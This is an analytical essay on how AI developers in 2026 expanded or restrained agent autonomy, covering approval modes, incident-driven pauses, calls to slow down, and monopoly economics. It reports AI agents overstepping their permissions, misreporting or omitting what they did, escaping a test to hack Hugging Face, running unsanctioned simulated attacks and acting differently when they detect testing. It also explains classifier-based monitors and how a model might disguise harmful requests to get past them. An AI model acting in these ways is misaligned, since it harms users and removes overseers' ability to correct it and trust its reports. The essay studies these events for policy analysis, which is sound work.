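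The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so someone guarding a company's live database would presumably read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. Together, the results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with careful approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

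People who had chosen bypass mode in their settings kept it when the default changed. Those who had never chosen a mode had been approving actions manually, and they lost most of their prompts. But some of them also gained a check, because auto mode stops applying rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

Anthropic's product also encourages people to switch to auto mode. Its documentation describes a one-time prompt asking users who have saved a different default whether they want auto mode instead. Accepting would tighten supervision for someone who had saved bypass mode but loosen it for someone who had saved manual mode. In manual mode, a request to run a command can include an option that approves it and switches the session to auto mode. When Claude presents a plan, the first option normally approves it and starts auto mode.

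According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, though Claude still asks questions when the user's instructions rely on them. In February Anthropic described these questions as an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask them. The classifier only partly replaces them, because it can block a dangerous command but is unlikely to block harmless code that solves the wrong problem.

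The order of the changes doesn't suggest that Anthropic was simply trying to sell more tokens. It began with subscription plans, where heavier use can cost it money, and stopped charging those users for the classifier's tokens. Business customers who pay by use came later. By 28 September, a new version of Claude Code had made auto mode the default more widely (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). The documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, although organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law start in manual mode.

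Anthropic advertised a commercial benefit of auto mode. It said that among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted the mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The keenest programmers may have adopted it first, so the mode may account for only part of the difference.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence for this step is thinner, because Anthropic says the figures in its announcement are specifically for Claude Code. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit with version-control software, which keeps earlier copies of the code, but someone using an app for office work can't take back a sent email.

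### Codex and Antigravity

OpenAI's Codex has moved in a similar direction but kept a stricter default. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026) describes early versions with three presets, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto. OpenAI later separated the sandbox from the approval rules. In the usual set-up, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks the user before going outside it.

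In April 2026 OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent decides on approval requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the number of interruptions fell from 720 to three.

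In tests on constructed cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. Auto-review doesn't check what the agent does within the sandbox, and a model that deliberately hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Trębacz and colleagues justify Auto-review mainly by what users were already doing. Frustrated by approval requests, some users gave Codex full access to their computers, wrote rules that were too permissive or approved commands they didn't understand. But OpenAI also has its own ambitions for autonomy. Trębacz and colleagues want a future in which people can trust agents with the same permissions as employees, and note that by the "far future" they may mean late 2026. Auto-review mode already accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the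 Codex desktop app.

OpenAI has not made the same choice for its customers. OpenAI's *权限* (a Chinese version of its "Permissions" page) recommends asking for approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, Auto-review and full access appear in the permissions menu only after users enable them in the settings, and users must then select the mode separately. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI made Auto-review easier to start from the command line in August. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the old full-auto option, which ran Codex in its sandbox with no approvals. The first change steers people who approve actions manually towards review by a model, and the second does the same for people who ran Codex without approvals.

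Google's coding agent Antigravity began with a looser default. According to Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, the standard setting for terminal commands was "Auto", which let the agent decide which commands were safe to run without asking. According to the technology firm Altamira, new users chose during set-up how much autonomy they wanted. The recommended option was "agent-assisted" development, in which the agent makes progress but checks in when it needs approval.

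Google's guidance has since tended to favour user review. Another Agentpedia guide reports that Google labels the setting that always runs commands "high autonomy, high risk" and recommends that users review plans. According to Google's tutorial, users of Antigravity 2.0 can require review of every command and file access, and can set different rules for each project.

Some users want fewer interruptions than this. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a post on Google's forum, x43 complained that the agent kept asking for permission even with every setting on automatic, and requested "some sort of auto-classifier mode". Google has been developing model-based checks, though for a different purpose. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google Cloud preview in which a judge model blocks actions that break a customer's own rules.

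| Change | Who moved first | Default | Prompts to loosen | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code adds auto mode, March 2026 | Users who had turned off checks | Manual approval | None at launch that Anthropic describes | Accommodation |
| Claude Code changes its default, from August 2026 | A large minority of users | Review by a model | Yes, at several points | Promotion |
| Claude apps change their default, October 2026 | Unclear | Review by a model | Unclear | Promotion |
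| Codex adds Auto-review, April 2026 | Users frustrated by approvals | Approval outside the sandbox | No, users enable it in settings | Accommodation |
| Antigravity's early settings | Google | The agent decides which commands need approval | Set-up recommends a middle option | Mild promotion |
| Antigravity's later guidance | Google, towards more review | Varies by setting | No, Google warns of the risk | Some restraint |

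Both users and developers have increased autonomy. In Claude Code and Codex, some users were running agents with few or no checks before the developer offered a model to do the checking. Anthropic then changed its default to match that minority's preference, including for people who had expressed no preference. OpenAI faced much the same demand but kept approval as the default, so demand alone didn't force Anthropic to make the change. A change can count as promoting autonomy even if it reduces accidents, because promotion is judged by who is increasing autonomy.

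### Should the law require approval of every action?

In its February study, Anthropic advised policymakers not to require people to approve every action an agent takes, arguing that such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended focusing on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene when necessary.

Anthropic's evidence at the time was mainly that experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more. This shows how people prefer to supervise an agent, but not whether their way is as safe, because the study didn't compare accident rates. The August experiment is more relevant. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 prompts, a law that produces more prompts will probably prevent few accidents.

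Older research on warnings supports the same conclusion. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. OpenAI's team adds that frequent approval requests can make people less safe by leading them to turn off the checks altogether.

This advice serves Anthropic's commercial interest, since approvals limit how much work it can sell. Anthropic also collected the data, chose the measures and decided what to publish. That interest doesn't refute the evidence, and the research on browser warnings came from people who weren't selling AI agents. But policymakers should want someone else to repeat the experiment before they rely on it, preferably with professionals working on systems they care about.

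The objection is more persuasive against the broader conclusion that the law should require no approvals at all. Anthropic doesn't go that far, since its usage policy requires human review in some sensitive areas. Its data also suggest that people take some approvals seriously. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of Claude's plans. Many of the plan rejections may only be requests for a different design. Still, people seem more willing to object to a plan for the whole task than to a single command.

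Digital Applied proposes that agents should ask for permission only before actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, so an agent that takes 200 actions would ask 1.6 times on average. So few interruptions are a weak reason to reject the rule. The harder problem is recognising irreversible actions in advance. The 0.8% figure is itself a model's estimate, and an agent that wrongly classifies a file as backed up may delete the only copy without asking.

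Anthropic's preferred standard, that people should be able to monitor and intervene, is also difficult to meet. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so a person who can stop an agent at any time may still not know when to do it.

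People who pay attention may still defer to the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when they later explained their decisions. Following the agent was not an error, since both options were defensible, but the analysts exercised much less independent judgment than their employers might assume.

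A legal standard based on the ability to intervene would therefore need a way to measure that ability. Regulators could adapt Anthropic's experiment. A company that runs agents in a sensitive field could occasionally insert a fake dangerous request that can't take effect and record whether it gets stopped. The test would work for a human reviewer, a classifier or both together, and the company could choose whichever caught enough of the requests. The results would come from the company's own workplace, so a regulator wouldn't have to rely on figures from the developer that sells the agent.

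## Cases in which developers held back

In 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model's release and paused some of its development, and Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model and refused to let the American military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. These cases are the strongest evidence against the view that developers only promote autonomy. How much each one counts depends on what the company gave up, for how long, and whether a rival supplied the same thing.

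### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model expected to be more autonomous than GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned to launch the next month. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model would have carried out more complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human assistance. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, also describes work without human help as one of the main improvements people expected.

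OpenAI shelved the model because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had performed worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model would also go beyond its task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

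These two faults are worse together, because a user who isn't watching an agent relies on the agent's own report to learn what it did. Suppose a hypothetical agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and reports 90% of those violations. The user will miss two violations in every 1,000 tasks. If the agent oversteps in 4% of tasks and reports only 80% of the violations, the user will miss eight, so two modest declines can quadruple the number of hidden violations.

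The cancellation was a delay, and it had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Promising to switch is much easier than switching, so we can't infer from these reactions how many customers left. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the decision as publicity, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

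GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about a week before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it didn't lose its whole investment.

The successor only partly solved the problem. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These omissions are less serious than concealing an unauthorised action, but they also leave a user who wasn't watching with a wrong idea of what happened.

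OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, because such an agent is a defective product. The decision still counts as restraint, because OpenAI gave up a launch it could have gone ahead with. But the autonomy it restrained was autonomy that users had not granted, and OpenAI didn't suggest that users should grant less.

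The decision held OpenAI's unreleased model to a stricter standard than GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on sale. Jackson reports that on the same day the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave better in real use.

### The pause after the Hugging Face incident

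In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Accounts differ on how much work the company paused in response. Seetharaman of Reuters wrote that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, based on OpenAI's own account, that the company paused some frontier training.

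Two models took part in the hack. One was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale and was still OpenAI's most advanced public model on 1 September.

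OpenAI had a reasonable argument for continuing to sell Sol. It had switched off its production safeguards for the test, and later testing led it to believe that they would have prevented the incident. Customers had to rely on OpenAI's claim about this. Still, the pause delayed OpenAI's development work but lost it little or no revenue, and it left no gap in the market for a rival to fill.

Another delay followed in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that report. By then it had decided that the model did reach the critical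 level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it limited the strongest cyber tools to a small group of trusted testers.

The new internal controls may matter more than the two-week pause, because OpenAI kept them when it resumed work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the models do and write in their reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. These controls restrict agents inside OpenAI, where a dangerous model runs first, but don't change how much unsupervised work a customer can give an agent.

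### Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

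The programme limited who could use Mythos, but not how independently it worked for those who had it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell widely, but used it heavily itself and delegated research to it. In March, before announcing Mythos, the company polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would without any AI. Anthropic reports the poll in *When AI builds itself* and says there that the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

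Most customers waited about two months for a model in this class. In June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Because Fable's safeguards cover hacking and biology, Anthropic continued to restrict some dangerous skills while it advertised the model's ability to work alone for days. (Anthropic also suspended both models for several weeks in the summer, but to comply with government export controls, so that interruption wasn't voluntary restraint.)

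It is hard to estimate how much money Anthropic lost by limiting access to Mythos, because it was short of computers and could use the ones it had to serve other customers. Anthropic's safeguards have probably cost it some sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention rules, which Anthropic uses for safety monitoring, among the company's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

In June Anthropic warned that many other companies might have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards. OpenAI caught up only three months later with Astra, but it too reserved its strongest hacking tools for trusted testers. This is better evidence that restraint can spread than the slow adoption of signed web requests among agent makers. But the government was also watching hacking abilities closely by then, and OpenAI had just seen its own agents attack another company,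 so it might have imposed the limit without Anthropic's example.

### The refusal on autonomous weapons

Of the developers that held back, Anthropic faced the most serious visible consequences. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

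Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. By late October the company had held its position for eight months.

Anthropic said the designation could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That figure may be high, because Anthropic is fighting the decision and has a reason to emphasise the damage. But it also warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation whatever the courts decided, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic could have avoided these risks by agreeing to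 the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract, but that alone doesn't establish that OpenAI allowed the uses Anthropic had refused. If any capable supplier does allow them, Anthropic's refusal affects who builds the weapons but not whether they act without human approval. This is Kraakman's problem of a gatekeeper whose customers can go elsewhere.

Anthropic's refusal was a ban on a type of use, but unlike a ban on designing weapons, it was partly about autonomy, because Anthropic objected to weapons acting without a person in control. Few of its customers build weapons, and the objection doesn't apply to the software companies and offices that buy most of its agents' work.

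| Case | Kind of restraint | How long it lasted | Cost to the company | Whether a rival filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay | About two to seven weeks | A missed launch and some angry customers | Partly, with Fable 5.2 |
| Pause after the Hugging Face incident | Delay | Two weeks | Development time | No gap in sales to fill |
| Mythos | Limit on access | Two months for general use, continuing for hacking skills | Unknown, probably small while computers were scarce | OpenAI caught up in five months and set a similar limit |
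| Autonomous weapons | Ban on a use | At least eight months | Federal business, and possibly billions of dollars | OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract |

None of the four cases lowered the autonomy of a product already on sale, but smaller and less publicised changes did, such as OpenAI's removal of the full-auto option from Codex and Anthropic's November rules for dangerous machinery. Neither change seems likely to have cost the developer much revenue, since Codex users could choose automated review instead and most Claude customers don't operate dangerous machines.

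### Calls to slow down together

Calls for the whole industry to slow down are weaker evidence of restraint, because a company can make them without giving anything up itself. The calls in 2026 were mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. That would be extreme autonomy, but it would occur inside the developers' own research departments rather than in the products they sell.

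Anthropic made its call on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The paper reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Favaro and Clark argued that if agents also came to do the research, rare faults in today's models could grow as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

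They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expected Anthropic to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require several developers in different countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Each would also have to check that the others had stopped, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. One company could pause immediately, but they thought this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change which company led.

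Anthropic's call for a pause was more conditional than some of the coverage suggested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that the company was urging an industrywide pause just as it prepared to sell shares. The Miami Herald noted that the call came three days after Anthropic announced its confidential filing, and quoted Leo Fan, founder of the computing start-up Cysic. Fan argued that a pause only a few developers could carry out starts to look like a way to keep competitors out. Its effect would depend on the rules, because the leaders would keep their lead if everyone stopped, but the others would catch up if only the leaders did.

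*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's reasoning about pausing alone ignores many of the effects such a pause could have. It describes Mythos as an apparent wake-up call. One company's announcement in April prompted a government response, so a costly pause by a leading developer might also move governments or rivals. It might equally only send customers to OpenAI. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause achieves little is plausible, but no leading developer has paused for long enough to test it.

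The call with the widest support was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counts 1,224 signatories. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need more time, they wrote, but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't yet ask any company to slow down.

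An early count gives a rough idea of where the support came from.

| Company | Signatories | Employees, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the company presumably found all of it acceptable.

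Signing the statement didn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately and sensibly vague, so that people with different views of the risk could sign it.

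Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Anthropic had made no such promise in June. Pachocki thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, partly because OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less reliable.

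Yet the essay also explains why OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement. Pachocki called this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI announced on the same day that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Pachocki's best argument for continuing was that the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI. He also wanted governments or auditors to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into requirements for everyone.

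The words "as needed" let OpenAI decide when to stop. Three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This was consistent with the promise but didn't really test it, because OpenAI only withheld a release and kept developing the same base model. A better test would be whether OpenAI chose not to train a larger model when it had the computers to do so.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing alone

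Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in the same month that it acted alone in refusing the Pentagon. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the commitment with published goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the old commitment the only brake in a policy that otherwise described process.

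Anthropic's prospectus seems to take the same position. Mowshowitz lists among its main points that Anthropic won't pace frontier development by itself and that most measures have to apply across the industry. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

These are a critic's paraphrases, not Anthropic's words, but other evidence supports them to different degrees. The point about pacing alone closely matches what Anthropic wrote in June. The point about the business plan is more surprising, because in June Anthropic used "closing the loop" to describe a possible future stage that it said was not inevitable and could increase the risk of losing control. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic presented this stage as a commercial necessity in October, after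 giving it in June as the reason to build a brake.

The passages that Nolan quotes from the filing support the same conclusion but don't prove it. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It added that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure alignment might decline. So it was already delegating research to agents despite the risks it described. Anthropic doesn't say in these passages that the company will fail unless the agents take over completely.

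As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic doesn't have to keep pace with its rivals regardless of the consequences. On the cover of its prospectus, it states its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its case against slowing down alone therefore rests on a judgment about what a lone pause would achieve. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates what the company would give up for safety, because Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company to investors.

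### Sincerity, selective restraint and cheap talk

One explanation for this record is that developers sincerely want to restrain AI but competition stops them. The weapons dispute is good evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic kept to its position after the penalties became clear. The public statements also fit this explanation, since nearly all of them make slowing down conditional on rivals doing the same.

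But competition leaves developers more room to hold back than the statements suggest. OpenAI paused much of its development for two weeks and cancelled a flagship launch without waiting for other developers to do the same. Five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the release of OpenAI's first model with critical hacking abilities. A developer with a five-month lead could pause for two weeks and lose about a tenth of it. Competition also didn't force Anthropic to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, since OpenAI kept a stricter default in Codex.

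A company that wants restraint but fears its rivals should also welcome rules that bind all of them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have objected to how those bills were written, and requiring audits is different from requiring companies to slow down. Still, opposition to mandatory audits is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's hope that auditors will enforce common safety standards.

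Another explanation is that developers restrain dangerous capabilities while promoting everyday autonomy. This fits the timing well: in August 2026, OpenAI was delaying Astra because of its hacking abilities while Anthropic was making auto mode the default for users who had not asked for it. In September, OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber tools and told customers to delegate with greater confidence. Fable also restrains dangerous capabilities and promotes everyday autonomy in the same product.

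GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI cancelled it for faults that could appear in any office task rather than for a special skill like hacking. It seems more accurate to say that developers restrain dangerous skills and unauthorised actions, and promote the unattended work that customers authorise. This policy is reasonable if developers can separate the two kinds of autonomy. The Astra case suggests that they can't always do so, because a customer who had authorised a long unattended run would have been unlikely to notice that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

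The least charitable explanation is that developers talk about restraint because it is easy and brings good publicity. This fits the joint statements best, because they included no request that anyone slow down at the time. Some insiders hold a similar view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed that the company "is trying its best". Easy publicity can't explain why Anthropic accepted a ban on federal use of its products, or why OpenAI cancelled a launch that customers were waiting for.

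Selective restraint explains most of the record, and sincerity and empty talk each explain part of it. The best way to distinguish these explanations would be to find a case in which a developer limited agents' autonomy in an ordinary product while its rivals did not. Anthropic could provide one by making manual approval the default again in its Claude apps for office work, where it has published less evidence for auto mode than in programming. Subscribers pay a flat rate, so the change would cost Anthropic little revenue unless they left, and competition would be a weak explanation for a decision not to try it.

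## What economic models predict about concentration

The simplest economic model of monopoly predicts that a more dominant AI company would spread autonomy more slowly, though critics of the few companies that supply frontier models often assume it would do so faster. A monopolist that cares only about profit sells less than competing firms would, because selling more means lowering its price. It can therefore limit the spread of a harmful product without intending to. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan applied this reasoning to products that cause external harm, meaning harm to people who neither buy nor sell them.

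### A monopolist sells fewer agents

Suppose customers will rent Q agents at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each agent costs 20 to supply and does 30 of harm to outsiders, which neither the developer nor the customer pays for. Competing developers undercut one another until the price falls to 20, and they rent out 80 agents. A government that counted the harm would put the full cost of each agent at 50 and want only 50 agents rented out.

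A monopolist that charges everyone the same price sells fewer still. To sell one more agent, it has to cut the price of all the others by 1, so its extra revenue is 100 − 2Q. It stops at 40 agents, where that revenue equals the cost of 20, and charges 60 for each. Markets with a few firms sell a number in between. In Cournot's model, each firm chooses its quantity given what the others sell, and *n* firms together sell 80*n*/(*n* + 1) agents, or 64 for four firms. The net benefit in the table is what the agents are worth to customers, minus the cost of supplying them and the harm to outsiders.

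| Market | Agents | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Best for society | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Two Cournot firms | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,244 |
| Four Cournot firms | 64 | 36 | 1,152 |
| Competition | 80 | 20 | 800 |

Overselling falls by about half when four firms share the market, and a monopolist sells slightly too few agents. The monopolist limits sales to increase its profit, not out of restraint, but outsiders still suffer less harm. This partly makes up for the missing premise in the argument from few gatekeepers.

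Whether the monopolist sells too few agents or too many depends on how much harm each one does. If each did 10 of harm, the best number would be 70, and the monopolist, selling 40, would sell 30 too few. If each did 60, the best number would be 20, and even the monopolist would sell twice that. *Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook chapter by O'Reilly, gives the general rule that competition always produces too much external harm, while other market structures may produce too much or too little. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm an average agent does, so we can't use the rule to determine whether today's developers sell too many agents or too few.

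Market power also changes what a government should do about the harm. A tax of 30 per agent would lead competing firms to sell 50, the best number. The same tax would cut a monopolist's sales from 40 to 25 and the net benefit from 1,200 to about 938. With four firms, it would cut sales from 64 to 40 and raise the net benefit slightly, from 1,152 to 1,200. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) similarly found that such taxes might be useful when the distortion from market power is small.

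The oil market provides evidence of Buchanan's effect. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) estimate that the market power of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, reduced carbon dioxide emissions by over 67 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2021. They value the avoided climate damage at about $4.1 trillion, more than the loss from distorting where oil was produced. But oil suits the theory unusually well, because burning one barrel does roughly as much damage as burning another. AI agents vary much more. A developer could sell half as many agents and still increase the total time they work unattended, by letting each one work alone for ten times as long.

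### How a dominant developer can sell more

The monopolist in the example turns customers away because it charges everyone the same price. If it could charge each customer the most that customer would pay, it could make an extra sale without lowering the price for anyone else. It would then sell to everyone willing to pay at least 20, so sales would return to 80 and profit would double from 1,600 to 3,200. No developer can do this perfectly, but negotiated contracts, subscription tiers and cheaper models for customers willing to pay less all help developers come closer.

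*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares two ways for a model provider to charge the firms that build on its model. A fee per token makes each extra use more expensive, so the firms use fewer tokens. If the provider instead charges its own cost of processing the tokens plus a fixed fee, the firms pay only that cost for extra use, and the fee doesn't discourage it. A dominant developer that collected its profit through fixed fees would therefore restrict use much less than one that marked up every token.

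Advertising can also cancel Buchanan's effect. If a campaign convinces customers that agents are worth 80 more than they thought, demand becomes P = 180 − Q. The monopolist's sales rise from 40 to 80, and its profit before paying for the campaign rises from 1,600 to 6,400. The best number of agents for society rises from 50 to 130 if the campaign informs customers of real benefits, but stays at 50 if it only makes them overconfident.

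A monopolist has more reason to pay for such a campaign than a firm with rivals. The monopolist gains 4,800 from the rise in demand, while each of four Cournot firms gains 768. If the campaign costs 1,000, the monopolist will run it, but none of the four will do so alone. Without it, the four firms together sell 64 agents, fewer than the 80 the monopolist sells with it. The ranking reverses because this kind of advertising makes people want agents in general, so a firm that pays for it also helps its rivals. Firms with rivals also have reason to advertise their own agent as the best, and the frontier developers' launch pages contain some of both kinds of advertising.

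Large developers may also have lower costs per user, because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the extremely high cost of training the most notable barrier start-ups face. In the example, each of four firms earns 256 before paying for training. If training cost 300, only three firms could cover it. A fixed cost like this concentrates the market without changing how many agents a monopolist wants to sell.

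The cost of supplying each agent also affects how many are sold, but not by enough to reverse the ranking here. A monopolist with no supply costs would sell 50, still fewer than four firms with a unit cost of 20. A monopolist with a unit cost of 20 would outsell four firms only if their unit cost exceeded 50. Costs that fall with experience give a dominant developer a further reason to expand, because each sale today lowers the cost of supplying later ones.

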